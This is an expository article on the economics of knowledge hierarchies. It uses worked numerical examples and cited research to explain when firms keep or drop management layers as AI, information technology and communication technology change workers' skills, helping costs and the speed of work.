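# When new technology removes management layers, and when two-layer firms become single-layer firms

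## What a layer is and why firms have more than one

In a typical customer-support firm, front-line agents answer calls and messages, resolve most of them, and pass the rest to a smaller group of specialists who know the products better and earn more. Economists call this arrangement a knowledge hierarchy, and each tier of people in it a layer. Large companies have many layers, with managers above the specialists and executives above the managers. For decades people have predicted that new technology, first computers and cheap communication and now artificial intelligence (AI), would reduce the number of layers. A machine that handles routine cases or answers agents' questions takes over work that used to occupy a whole layer. Whether that layer disappears or only shrinks depends on why the firm had it.

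Suppose an agent at the support firm can resolve 80% of cases alone and a specialist could resolve 95%. Twenty agents take one case each, resolve 16 and send the other four up to a specialist. If a specialist spends a quarter as long on each case as an agent does, those four cases take up all of one specialist's time. The specialist can resolve three-quarters of the cases that agents can't, which is three of the four. The 21 people therefore resolve 19 of the 20 cases.

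A *worker* is whoever takes on a case first, and z is the share of cases a worker can resolve alone (0.8 in this example). An *expert* answers workers' questions instead of taking cases first, and s is the share of all cases an expert can resolve (0.95). An *escalation* is a worker passing an unresolved case up to an expert. The *helping cost*, h, is the expert's time that one escalation uses, as a share of the time one case takes a worker (0.25). The *span of control* is the number of workers each expert serves (20).

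Most of this notation comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025), which calls the expert a "solver" (older papers often say "manager"). The span, n, is the number of workers it takes to fill one expert's day, so h × n × (1 − z) = 1. For the support firm, 0.25 × 20 × 0.2 = 1. The model assumes that an expert spends the same time on an escalation whether or not the expert knows the answer, so the one case in twenty that nobody can solve still takes a quarter of a case's worth of specialist time.

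A *two-layer firm* has workers with experts above them. In a *single-layer firm* everyone takes cases and nobody's job is to help or direct anyone else. Ide and Talamàs model the single-layer firm as one person working alone. This loses no generality, since their model has no fixed costs and people who never consult each other produce the same amount whether they work in one firm or in separate ones.

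### Keeping routine work away from the experts

The support firm's way of working is called management by exception. Workers at the bottom handle routine cases and pass only the exceptions up. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, describing his job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." He wrote that the details never got up to him.

Firms have more than one layer because an expert can reuse the same knowledge without wearing it out, but has only so many hours in which to use it. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of the field, starts from this point. When a specialist spends an hour resetting passwords, their rare knowledge goes unused for that hour. If less knowledgeable people reset the passwords, the specialist can spend the time on cases where the extra knowledge matters.

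There are two obvious alternatives, and the case for a second layer depends on both of them being worse.

The firm could train all the agents to the specialists' level, so that nobody would need to ask for help. But each agent would seldom meet a given rare problem, so the firm would pay twenty times over for knowledge that each person hardly used. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg quote the economist Harold Demsetz: "Direction substitutes for education." They add that even if all 21 people started out identical, the firm would gain by having most of them learn the common problems and one learn the rare ones. Where people do differ in skill, the hierarchy also puts the most skilled where they can apply their skill to the most cases.

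The other alternative is to sort the cases before anyone works on them. If the firm could tell from the first line of a message that a case was hard, it could send it straight to a specialist, and no agent would need to ask for help. Ide and Talamàs assume that the firm can't do this, because nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone has tried it, and an expert can't write out a plan for it in advance. They call this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that people have it from experience and can't fully put it into rules. Real support firms do some sorting, if only crudely with phone menus, so the assumption is a simplification, though probably not a bad one for the cases that end up with specialists.

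Specialists can pass the problems they can't solve to a third layer, and so on up. In *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015), adding a top manager to deal with the rarest problems lets everyone below know less and therefore cost less per unit of output. But the manager's large wage is a fixed cost, so the extra layer is worth paying for only if the firm has enough output to spread that cost over.

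Saving experts' time is one of several reasons firms have layers. Managers also check work, evaluate people and offer the prospect of promotion, so a firm might keep a layer even after workers stopped escalating problems to it.

### Four changes that go by the name of flattening

*Delayering* means removing a whole layer. The everyday word is "flattening", which people use for at least four changes: fewer layers, wider spans of control, fewer managers, and decisions made lower down. The word presumably covers all four because they often happen together, but any of them can happen without the others.

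A larger support firm might have 120 agents, who each still resolve 80% of cases alone, and a head of support above the specialists. At first, an escalation takes a specialist half as long as a case takes an agent, so the 24 cases that agents escalate in each round need 12 specialists. Better case notes then halve the time per escalation, so six specialists are enough. The last column shows what the firm would look like without the specialist layer.

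| | Before | Wider spans | Specialists' layer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specialists | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Agents | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Agents per specialist | 10 | 20 | none |
| Average direct reports per manager or specialist | 10.2 | 18 | 120 |
| Layers | 3 | 3 | 2 |

From the first column to the second, the firm halves its middle layer of specialists, and the average number of direct reports rises by more than three-quarters. But the firm still has three layers, hard cases follow the same route, and agents make the same decisions as before.

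Getting to the last column takes a much bigger change than getting to the middle one. All 24 escalations would go to the head of support, and even with the reduction in the time needed to help with each one, they would be full-time work for six people. For one person to handle them, the agents would have to resolve nearly 97% of cases without help instead of 80%.

Moving decisions down is another kind of change. If the firm let agents grant refunds that used to need a specialist's approval, its organization chart would not change right away, though the specialists might soon have less work because agents would escalate fewer cases.

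Recent reporting on AI and management confuses removing layers with cutting managers or widening spans. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* in Fortune, cites a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which about 41% of employees said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year. An employee who sees several managers leave may well answer yes even if no layer was removed. HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) relies on data about spans, reporting that managers had 12.1 direct reports on average in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and about 50% more than in 2013.

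Those averages come from the polling company Gallup, whose figures also show that the median team has held steady at about five or six people. A minority of very large teams pulls the average up, with 13% of managers now overseeing 25 people or more. Spans are therefore widening for some managers but not for most, and a change in spans is in any case weak evidence about layers.

Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, estimated the number of layers in more than 3,100 listed US companies between 2016 and 2023. The number changed in only 3.9% of firm-years, and three-quarters of those changes were increases, so companies lost a layer in roughly 1% of firm-years. This isn't directly comparable with the Korn Ferry survey, which covers a later year and asks employees, many of whom work for the same large companies. The estimate may also be slow to pick up cuts, because Ewens and Giroud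 rank jobs using data pooled over several years. Still, the gap between 1% and the survey's 41% is wide enough that the two figures probably measure different things.

### Why studies disagree about the number of layers

The number of layers in the support firm depends on whether the agents count as one. Caliendo and colleagues number production workers as layer 1 and managers from layer 2 upwards. Earlier papers in the same tradition, including Luis Garicano's founding paper of 2000, label the workers layer 0. A firm of agents and specialists therefore has two layers if we count the workers and one if we count only the people above them. Counting the workers is more convenient here, because "single-layer" then describes a firm where everybody does the work.

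Other researchers count only part of the firm. Many later writers cite *The Flattening Firm*, Rajan and Wulf's study of large US companies, for the claim that hierarchies have become flatter. Rajan and Wulf counted the levels between the chief executive and the division heads, meaning the lowest managers with responsibility for a profit centre. They separately recorded the number of people reporting to the chief executive, or span. Their count of levels leaves out front-line workers and their immediate managers, and a company could add or remove a tier of specialists without changing it.

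Caliendo and colleagues define a layer as a group of employees with similar knowledge who perform similar tasks, and Ewens and Giroud add that these employees have a comparable level of authority. Personnel records don't list knowledge or authority, so researchers use one of three substitutes to decide who belongs to which layer.

Some researchers get a firm's structure from the firm itself, or from a consultancy that has surveyed it. This is the most accurate method, but it only works for the few firms willing to share it.

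Most researchers use occupation codes to identify layers. Caliendo and colleagues had French data in which the codes are already hierarchical: owners who draw a wage, then senior staff and top managers, then supervisors, then clerks and blue-collar workers. They merged the clerks with the blue-collar workers because the two earn similar wages, which gives at most four layers, and most French manufacturing firms have fewer. These layers seem meaningful, because about half of the wage variation within firms is between them, and most firms fill them from the bottom up without skipping any.

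The weakness of this measure is that it has only four layers. A company with ten tiers could remove a middle one and show no change. In the support firm, agents and specialists might both fall under "clerks". If so, a researcher would record one layer where the theory has two, and would not notice if the specialists disappeared.

Ewens and Giroud collected online résumés and tracked how people moved between roles within each company. If analysts often become associates and associates seldom become analysts, then associates rank higher. An algorithm searches for the ordering of roles that makes as many moves as possible look like promotions. If the order of two roles is uncertain because people move between them in both directions, the algorithm tends to put both in the same layer. By this method, the average listed US company has 9.5 layers, and the median is eight.

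The layer a person is assigned to depends on which colleagues are in the data. Ewens and Giroud checked their method on the investment bank Jefferies, where the career ladder is well known. With the whole company included, the method put most associates on layer eight, because so many other jobs sit between them and the analysts at the bottom. When they kept only the investment bankers, it put associates on layer three. The ranking was correct in both cases. The data are also incomplete, since the résumés cover about half the headcount of the median company.

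Ewens and Giroud tabulate 16 earlier studies. The layer counts range from two in US law firms (associates and partners) to 16 in one Argentine automotive firm, with four in most of the European studies that use occupation codes and an average of seven in Norway. Company size explains some of this spread, and differences in method explain much of the rest. It therefore makes little sense to compare counts across studies, or to infer a trend from studies that used different methods, and it is safer to rely on changes measured within one study.

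### The question in exact form

The 21 people in the small support firm resolve 19 cases a round when organised in two layers. If the specialist stops helping and takes cases like everyone else, the twenty agents together resolve 16 on average and the specialist resolves 0.95, for a total of 16.95. The second layer therefore adds about two cases a round. The people are the same in both arrangements, so their pay can be left out of the comparison.

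In the notation above, a two-layer firm of workers and experts resolves n × s cases, while the same people working side by side resolve n × z + s. The upper layer is worth having only while the first number is larger. That depends mainly on the helping cost, which sets how many workers one expert can serve.

New technology can raise the share of cases agents resolve alone, shorten each escalation, or answer the agents' questions in place of the specialist. It can also take over the routine cases entirely, in which case the firm may remove the lower layer and leave the specialists to handle the remaining cases.

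## When asking an expert is worth the expert's time

Economists have been refining the comparison between n × s and n × z + s for 25 years. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed that a knowledge hierarchy is a natural arrangement when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. People in his model choose what to learn. The version that Ide and Talamàs use takes each person's knowledge as given and limits firms to two layers, which makes it easier to find exactly when the upper layer stops being worth its members' time.

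### The value of an expert's time

Suppose a support team has less skilled agents than those described earlier. A worker can resolve half of all cases (z = 0.5), an expert can resolve 90% (s = 0.9), and an escalation takes the expert half as long as a case takes a worker (h = 0.5). In the time a worker spends on one case, four workers take four cases, resolve two and escalate two. Handling those two escalations takes the expert the same amount of time, so one expert serves four workers.

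Workers can solve the easiest 50% of cases and the expert can solve the easiest 90%, so the expert can solve four-fifths of the cases that workers can't. Of the two cases escalated, the expert solves 1.6 on average, so the five people solve 3.6 cases in a round. If the expert took cases like everyone else, the four workers would solve two and the expert 0.9, for a total of 2.9.

The same reasoning works for any z, s and h. A worker escalates a share 1 − z of cases, and the expert can resolve a share s − z that the worker can't, so an escalation succeeds with probability q = (s − z)/(1 − z). An expert who does nothing but help can deal with 1/h escalations in a round, which adds q/h solved cases to those the workers resolve by themselves. Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo (2014), in *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge*, value an expert's time in the same way. An expert who takes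 cases instead adds s. The workers resolve the same number unaided in both arrangements, so they drop out of the comparison, and the second layer is worth having when q/h is greater than s, or

q > h × s.

The left side is the chance that a question leads to a solved case. The right side is the number of cases the expert could have resolved in the time the question took. For the team above, 0.8 is well over 0.45.

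*The Knowledge Economy at the Turn of the Twentieth Century* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) gives the same condition as a limit on the helping cost: h < (s − z)/(s × (1 − z)). For this team the limit is about 0.89, so helping would still be worthwhile if each escalation took nearly as long as a case. The limit never exceeds 1, so everyone prefers to work alone if explaining takes as long as doing, as *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) also notes. The 2006 paper adds that people with the same knowledge never form a two-layer firm, because none of them can solve a problem that the others can't.

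### When workers get better

Suppose training or better documentation raises the share of cases workers can resolve, while the expert can still resolve 90% and an escalation still takes half a round.

| Share a worker resolves alone (z) | Workers per expert (n) | Escalations that succeed (q) | Cases resolved with the expert helping | Cases the same people resolve alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 80% | 3.6 | 2.9 |
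| 0.70 | 6.7 | 67% | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 50% | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| 0.85 | 13.3 | 33% | 12.0 | 12.2 |

As z rises, each expert serves more workers, but the firm's advantage over working alone shrinks. It disappears when z reaches s(1 − h)/(1 − hs), which is about 0.82 here. At that point one expert serves eleven workers, and the twelve people resolve 9.9 cases whether they work as a team or alone. Above that value, the firm would do better with a single layer.

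The firm always has enough workers to fill the expert's time with questions, but those questions have become harder to answer. Workers now solve the easy and moderately difficult cases themselves, and the expert can't solve most of the rest. Fuchs and colleagues make the general point that a problem is harder, on average, if a more knowledgeable person has already failed to solve it. At z = 0.85, the expert spends two-thirds of the day on cases the expert can't solve.

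An outside observer would see this firm's spans of control widen for a long time with no change in the number of layers, and then see the whole upper layer disappear.

Near the threshold, though, the layer changes output only slightly. At z = 0.80, eleven people produce about 1% more if one of them helps the others, and at z = 0.85 they produce about 2% less. Almost any other consideration could outweigh a difference that small, such as the cost of reorganizing or the benefit of having someone to train newcomers. So the threshold is where the layer stops being worthwhile for saving time alone, and a real firm might remove it well before or long after that point.

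The threshold also depends heavily on the helping cost. In the 21-person support firm described earlier, where an escalation takes a quarter of a round, the agents would have to resolve about 93% of cases, up from 80%, before the specialist did better by taking cases.

### When the work gets faster

Many tools let workers finish each case faster without changing which cases they can resolve. Ide and Talamàs fix the pace of work at one case per round, so the simple arithmetic that follows is an addition to their model, not one of their results.

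Suppose a tool speeds up ordinary work by a factor of k, for workers and experts alike, but an escalation still takes the expert half of an old round. With z = 0.5, s = 0.9 and k = 2, each worker takes two cases in a round and escalates one, so the expert can serve only two workers. Together, these three people resolve 3.6 cases, as many as five people did before. If they all worked alone at double speed, the workers would resolve one case each and the expert 1.8, for a total of 3.8. The second layer is therefore no longer worth the expert's time, even though nobody's knowledge has changed.

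An expert who helps all day still adds q/h solved cases, because the tool does nothing to shorten the conversation. An expert who takes cases now resolves k × s of them. The condition for a second layer becomes

q > h × k × s,

and this team fails it once k passes about 1.8.

The firm removes the management layer when doing a task becomes quicker than explaining it. This rule is exact if the expert can resolve every case, and with h = 0.5 the crossover is then at k = 2. If the expert sometimes fails, the firm removes the layer a little earlier. At k = 1.8, this team's expert takes nearly 90% as long to help with a case as to do one, and a fifth of the help doesn't resolve the case.

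The effect comes entirely from the tool speeding up the expert's own work. If only the workers became faster, the expert would serve fewer of them but would still resolve just 0.9 of a case per round by working alone, and the condition would go back to q > h × s. A tool that speeds up only beginners therefore gives the firm no new reason to drop the second layer. A tool that shortens escalations by the same factor as the work doesn't either, because h falls as k rises and the two cancel.

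Better workers and faster work can both reduce a firm to one layer, but they first move its span of control in opposite directions. Before the management layer disappears, the span grows from four workers to eleven as z rises, but falls from four to about two and a quarter as k rises. So the direction in which the span is changing doesn't reliably show whether a firm is about to lose a layer.

### Cheaper help and better experts

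When workers become skilled enough that an expert layer is no longer worthwhile, reducing the time the expert spends on each question can make it worthwhile again. At z = 0.85, the team resolves fewer cases than the same people working alone if h = 0.5, but more if h is below about 0.37. With h = 0.25, one expert serves nearly 27 workers, and the firm resolves 24.0 cases, compared with 23.6 for the same people working alone.

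A better expert has the same effect. Raising s from 0.90 to 0.92 would be just enough to restore the layer at z = 0.85. The expert would also resolve more cases working alone, but a helper applies the extra knowledge to thirteen workers' cases instead of one person's.

At the limit s = 1, the expert can resolve every case, so q is 1 whatever the workers know, and the condition reduces to h < 1. With h = 0.5, an expert who helps adds two solved cases per round and an expert who works alone adds one, so the two-layer firm always resolves one more case than the same people working alone. If workers resolve half of all cases, the expert has a team of four, and the firm resolves 4 cases against 3. If they resolve 99%, the expert has a team of 200, and the firm resolves 200 against 199. Improving the workers' knowledge alone therefore widens the expert's span but never removes the layer when s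 = 1.

Even with a perfect expert, a firm may be too small to keep a separate expert layer. If 50 workers each resolve 99% of their cases, they send up only one case every two rounds, which keeps the expert busy a quarter of the time. The expert would naturally spend the other three-quarters taking cases directly, which brings the firm close to having a single layer. The theory avoids this problem by letting each expert have exactly enough workers to fill the day, even if that number isn't whole. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an expert has to find enough suitable workers and cope with an unpredictable number of questions.

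### From one firm to a whole market

An expert whose team no longer needs much help can work alone or help a weaker team instead. So the economy won't necessarily have fewer two-layer firms when a particular one stops being worthwhile.

In the simplest market that Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg analyse, there are only two kinds of people. In their 2006 example, skilled people can solve 70% of problems and less skilled people 30%, and there are four less skilled people for every skilled one. Their formulas give three ranges for the helping cost:

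- Above about 0.82, everyone works alone.
- Between about 0.36 and 0.82, all the skilled people lead teams, but there aren't enough of them to go round and some less skilled people still work alone.
- Below about 0.36, each expert can serve more than four workers, so there are now too many experts, and some go back to working alone.

At h = 0.2, an expert could serve seven workers, and about 44% of experts have no team. They work alone because the other experts can answer everybody's questions.

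When knowledge varies continuously, from people who can solve nothing to people who can solve everything, the least knowledgeable become workers and the most knowledgeable become experts. Anyone who works alone comes from the middle. Fuchs and colleagues worked out this case, and Ide and Talamàs use it to describe an economy without AI. People in the middle make poor workers because the problems they can't solve are hard, and poor experts because other experts know a lot more.

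The most knowledgeable workers also end up with the most knowledgeable experts. These workers ask fewer questions, so their expert can serve a larger team, and the experts who can solve the most problems gain the most from a larger team. Ide and Talamàs show that no other allocation of the same people would produce more.

Some two-layer firms survive in this market whenever the helping cost h is below 1. Asking an expert is worth the expert's time when q > h × s. For a worker who can solve nothing, z = 0 and q = s, which is always greater than h × s. An expert who can solve everything never spends time on a question they can't answer. These two therefore gain from working together as long as helping takes less time than the work itself.

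This guarantee holds only if some people are at or near each end of the range. If everyone in an occupation could resolve between 85% and 90% of cases, perhaps because a licensing exam kept the rest out, no two of them would gain from working together unless h were below about 0.37. Most real occupations presumably span more than this narrow range but less than the full one, so their second layers are less secure than the general result suggests.

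People work alone only when h is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how many people there are at each level of knowledge, and Ide and Talamàs put it at 3/4 when every level has the same number of people. In that case, the conditions in Fuchs and colleagues can be solved by hand and give these shares of the population.

| Helping cost (h) | Workers in teams | People working alone | Experts |
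|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 58% | 9% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 31% | 29% |

So an economy loses its second layer gradually, while a single firm might drop it all at once. People with middling knowledge leave teams first, and the teams that last longest pair the most and least knowledgeable people. At h = 0.99 about three-quarters of people work alone, and the last teams disappear only when h reaches 1.

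Speeding up all ordinary work has the same effect as raising the helping cost h, because only the product of h and the speed of work, k, matters. If h starts at 0.5, people begin to work alone once a tool makes everyone 1.5 times as fast. At 1.8 times as fast, 31% of people work alone, and at twice as fast, no teams are left.

Ide and Talamàs focus on helping costs below the threshold, where everyone belongs to a two-layer firm before AI arrives. Their main case therefore leaves out economies where some people already work alone and a technology could add to their number.

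Below the threshold, two-layer firms stay together because everyone in them earns more than they could produce alone. With h = 0.5 and equally many people at every level of knowledge, Ide and Talamàs's wage equations imply that someone who can solve nothing earns about 0.36 of a solved case per round by working for an expert, instead of nothing. Someone who can solve everything earns about 1.58 instead of 1. Fuchs and colleagues plot the case of h = 0.8, where the most knowledgeable person earns 1.25 and people in the middle earn only what they could produce alone. As each question takes more of an expert's time, teams have less extra output to share, and people in the middle are the first to have no reason to stay.

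A firm can also lose its expert layer while its workers go on asking experts for help, for example by replacing its specialists with an outside consultancy. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg show in their 2005 paper that three arrangements can produce the same division of labour. Experts and workers can belong to one firm, workers can pay outside consultants for answers, or workers can sell unsolved problems to someone who knows more. The theory therefore predicts who helps whom, but not whether they work for the same firm.

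Fuchs and colleagues give one reason to keep experts inside the firm. When nobody can verify what anyone else knows, people with middling knowledge have an incentive to pose as experts or to sell hard problems as easy ones. Deterring false experts would require charging experts to give advice, while deterring the sale of hard problems would require charging people to ask for help. A market where people pay question by question can't do both. A contract made in advance can, if the expert keeps the team's output and pays each worker a fixed wage plus a bonus for cases resolved without help.

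This argument applies only when helping takes enough of an expert's time that some people work alone, because those people have to be kept out of the market. When helping takes little time, firms have less reason to employ their own experts.

### What happens if the assumptions change

The second layer depends on experts' knowledge being tacit. If experts could write down everything they know, workers would look up the answer, z would rise to s, and the experts would have nothing to add. Writing down part of it would reduce what experts add. A manual that raised the share of cases this section's workers resolve from 50% to 85% would be enough to make the second layer uneconomic, as long as consulting it took no time. The assumption that knowledge is tacit is more plausible for judgement built up over years than for undocumented facts about a product that somebody could write up in a month.

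The collapse at z = 0.85 happens because nobody knows in advance how hard a problem is, so experts spend time on cases they can't resolve. If workers could recognise the cases the expert couldn't resolve either, and closed them without asking, one expert could serve 40 workers instead of 13. Those 41 people would resolve 36.0 cases, compared with 34.9 if they all worked alone.

Recognising hopeless cases quickly would even be enough for the layer to survive. In their 2005 paper, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg justify using the same h for every escalation by arguing that the worker has to explain the problem and the expert has to diagnose it before either learns whether the expert can help. If hopeless cases took the expert only half as long as the others, the expert at z = 0.85 would add one solved case per round by helping, compared with 0.9 by working alone.

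*Improving the Organization of Knowledge in Production by Screening Problems* (Carmona and Laohakunakorn, 2024) models firms in which people can learn to identify problems as well as solve them. When identifying a problem takes as much effort as solving it, the best organization is the familiar hierarchy. When identifying takes little effort, workers identify the problems that neither they nor the top managers can solve and send them straight to whoever can. Only problems that workers can neither solve nor identify go to the top. Sorting problems well therefore changes their route and may shorten it, but firms still need specialists.

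Another assumption is that knowledge is cumulative, so an expert knows everything the worker knows and more. The expert then couldn't resolve most of the cases that a good worker can't. At the opposite extreme, the expert's knowledge might be unrelated to the worker's, as when a lawyer helps an engineer. The expert would then resolve 90% of escalations however good the worker was, and helping would be worth the expert's time for any h below 1. At z = 0.85 and h = 0.5, the two-layer firm would resolve 13.1 cases, against 12.2 for the same people working alone. Real experts probably fall between the two extremes. A senior support agent has usually done the junior's job and knows most of what the junior knows, so the assumption fits a support firm quite well. It fits a hospital less well, because a specialist may have forgotten much of what a general practitioner does every day.

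The least realistic of these assumptions is that help takes up only the expert's time. Fuchs and colleagues say they adopt it for simplicity. The person asking may also spend time waiting for a senior colleague to be free and then explaining the problem from the beginning.

Let c be the worker's time used by one escalation, measured in rounds like h. The condition for a second layer then becomes

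q > h × s + c × z,

because the worker could have resolved c × z cases in the time spent asking. If the worker spends as long on the conversation as the expert does (c = h = 0.5), the layer disappears once workers can resolve 60% of cases, where previously it lasted until 82%. It also becomes much more fragile when the work speeds up. The original team, with z = 0.5, gives up its second layer once the tool makes ordinary work about 1.14 times as fast. Without the worker's cost, the speed-up had to reach 1.8. The published thresholds are therefore probably too generous to the second layer, at least in firms where asking for help means interrupting one's own work.

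A worker in a two-layer firm can escalate a problem only once. Ide and Talamàs describe this as a drawback of asking in addition to h, since a worker who asks somebody who can't help can't ask anyone else. The limit matters most when h is low. In *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge* (2004), Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg analyse an economy with equally many people at every level of knowledge and at most two layers. They find that if h were below 0.75, some people would gain by adding a third layer.

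Nobody works alone once the helping cost falls to this same value. As the cost falls in that economy, everyone first moves into two-layer firms, and any further fall gives some of those firms a reason to add layers.

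## Information technology and communication technology have different effects

Garicano's 2000 paper includes the cost of teaching workers and lets the firm choose both how much to teach them and how many layers to have. In this model, information technology and communication technology have opposite effects on the hierarchy, although both seem to make it less necessary. Information technology, such as databases and design software, makes answers easier to find, while communication technology, such as email and company networks, makes questions easier to send.

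### Learning an answer or asking for it

Suppose a specialist at the support firm costs $60 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each escalation, so each escalation costs $15. Learning to fix a particular fault takes an agent an hour, which costs $30, and the fix stays useful for a year. The agent should learn the fix if the fault comes up more than twice a year, and escalate it if it comes up less often.

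More generally, it pays to teach workers an answer if

how often the problem comes up × h × cost of the expert's time > cost of learning the answer.

Workers learn the common problems and experts learn the rare ones, which Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg explain in their 2014 survey with an argument from Garicano's paper. If experts knew the fix for a weekly fault and workers knew the fix for a yearly one, the two groups could swap. Each would have as much to learn as before and the firm would resolve the same cases, but workers would ask fewer questions.

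### What another layer saves and what it costs

Suppose 70% of the support firm's cases involve common faults, 27% less common ones and 3% rare ones, and the firm has to resolve every case. An untrained person costs the firm 100 per round, and each group of faults they learn adds 40. An agent who knows only the common faults therefore costs 140, and one who knows all three groups costs 220.

With two layers, agents learn the common and less common faults and ask an expert about the rare ones. With three, agents learn only the common faults, specialists handle the less common ones, and a senior expert handles the rare ones.

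The third layer saves 40 per agent in learning costs, but agents now escalate 30% of their cases to specialists, who cost 180 each. If an escalation takes 0.8 of a round, the specialists' time costs 0.8 × 0.3 × 180 = 43.2 per agent, slightly more than the layer saves. If a chat system halves the time per escalation, the specialists' time costs 21.6 per agent, and the layer produces a net saving of 18.4 per agent.

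The table shows the firm as it adopts the chat system, then searchable guides that make learning cheaper, and then much better guides. The last three columns give the cost per agent, including a share of the cost of everyone above them.

| | Cost of learning one group of faults | Helping cost (h) | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 0.8 | 220.0 | 185.3 | 188.5 |
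| With chat | 40 | 0.4 | 220.0 | 182.6 | 164.2 |
| With chat and guides | 10 | 0.4 | 130.0 | 121.6 | 126.0 |
| With chat and much better guides | 1 | 0.4 | 103.0 | 103.2 | 114.5 |

The cheapest number of layers goes from two to three, back to two, and then to one. A different two-layer firm, in which agents learn only the common faults and take the rest straight to people who know everything, is never the cheapest option here. These figures assume the firm is large enough to keep a senior expert fully occupied, which takes about 83 agents with chat.

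### When answers become cheap to find

If a searchable guide halves the time it takes to learn a fix, agents should learn any fix they need more than once a year, rather than only those they need more than twice. They then escalate fewer cases, and each escalation takes as long as before, so a specialist can serve more agents and spans widen.

The number of layers then tends to fall. In the example, the firm drops the specialists in the middle once it has the guides, because the specialists' time now costs 14.4 per agent and saves only 10 in learning. The firm keeps the senior expert until learning is almost free, partly because this expert can resolve every case.

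The prediction about layers is less secure than the others. In the numerical examples in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's 2005 paper, cheaper learning reduces the number of layers only when asking for help is expensive. When the communication cost h is 0.98, cheaper learning leads everybody to work alone. When h is 0.7, the same fall in learning costs takes some firms from two layers to three. In that second example, workers learn nothing while learning is expensive and pass on every problem, so an expert can help only 1.4 workers. Once learning is cheap, the best workers solve 78% of problems themselves. They pass on fewer problems, which probably makes another layer of experts worthwhile.

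### When questions become cheap to send

If a chat system halves the specialist's time per question, each question costs $7.50, and agents should learn only the fixes they need more than four times a year. Agents then know less and escalate more, so the firm can hire less skilled people or train them less. Economists call this centralization, because the firm solves a larger share of its problems near the top.

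The effect on spans is ambiguous, because each specialist gets more questions from each agent but spends less time on each question. The two-layer model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) gives exact formulas for this in its pre-AI benchmark, where experts can solve every problem. At the wage that makes the arithmetic simplest, workers learn to solve a share of problems equal to h. The last two columns show the same firm after the cost of learning halves.

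| Helping cost (h) | Share a worker solves alone | Workers per expert | Share solved alone, cheaper learning | Workers per expert, cheaper learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 6.3 | 100% | no experts needed |
| 0.50 | 50% | 4.0 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 5.3 | 38% | 6.4 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 11.1 | 15% | 11.8 |

As h falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the expert's span narrows from about six workers to four, because the number of questions grows faster than the time per question shrinks. Below 0.5, the span widens again. Cheaper learning, by contrast, widens the span in every row that still has experts, and at h = 0.8 it removes the expert layer.

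Not every model has this ambiguity. In Garicano's 2000 paper, easier communication widens spans, as it does in the 2005 examples. In all the models, it leads workers to learn less. Where firms can choose how many layers to have, it also favours more layers, because relying on other people's knowledge becomes easier. So a firm might add a layer of managers because it adopted email, which is the reverse of what people usually expect.

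### A test on manufacturers

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested some of these predictions on manufacturing firms in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2013; published in *Management Science* in 2014). They begin by contrasting ambassadors with nurses. Ambassadors lost most of their power to decide on war and peace when governments could reach them easily. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because they have the information at hand.

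The data on organization come from a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers. About 950 of the surveyed firms, in the United States and seven European countries, could be matched to a commercial database of the hardware and software that plants used. The firms had between 50 and 5,000 employees, and the median plant had 153.

They measured three things:

- **Plant managers' autonomy** combines how much a manager could invest without head office's approval with how much say the manager had over hiring, new products and sales.
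- **Workers' autonomy** records whether workers mostly decided both the pace of work and who did which task. They did in only about 8% of firms.
- **Span of control** is the number of people reporting directly to the plant manager, typically about seven.

The researchers use two of the technologies as proxies for how easily employees can find answers themselves. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software pools a company's data on orders, stocks, production and finance, so a plant manager can look up what only head office might otherwise know. Computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) software does something similar for production workers. Intranets, which the researchers identified from leased data lines between sites, are a proxy for how easily employees can ask others questions.

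ERP could belong in either group, since it also moves information around a company. To check, the researchers added questions to a survey of IT managers in German and Polish firms. On a five-point scale, the managers gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that ERP gave top management more and better information, and 2.8 to the statement that it sped up communication from the top to employees.

The table shows the estimates that control for education, computers per employee, firm size and other factors. Blank cells are combinations that the main tests leave out.

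| Technology | Plant managers' autonomy | Workers' autonomy | Plant manager's span |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | 0.19 standard deviations higher | | |
| CAD/CAM | | 10 percentage points higher | 28% wider |
| Intranet | 0.19 standard deviations lower | 4 points lower (not significant) | 2% narrower (not significant) |

The estimated effects have the signs the theory predicts wherever its prediction is clear. They also count against some rival explanations. Both ERP and intranets should have increased plant managers' autonomy if they mattered because they made coordination easier, or reduced it if they mattered because they let head office monitor plants more closely.

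The CAD/CAM results are the least certain because only about 3% of firms, equivalent to about 20 firms, had the software. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on spans of control runs from about 1% to about 60%.

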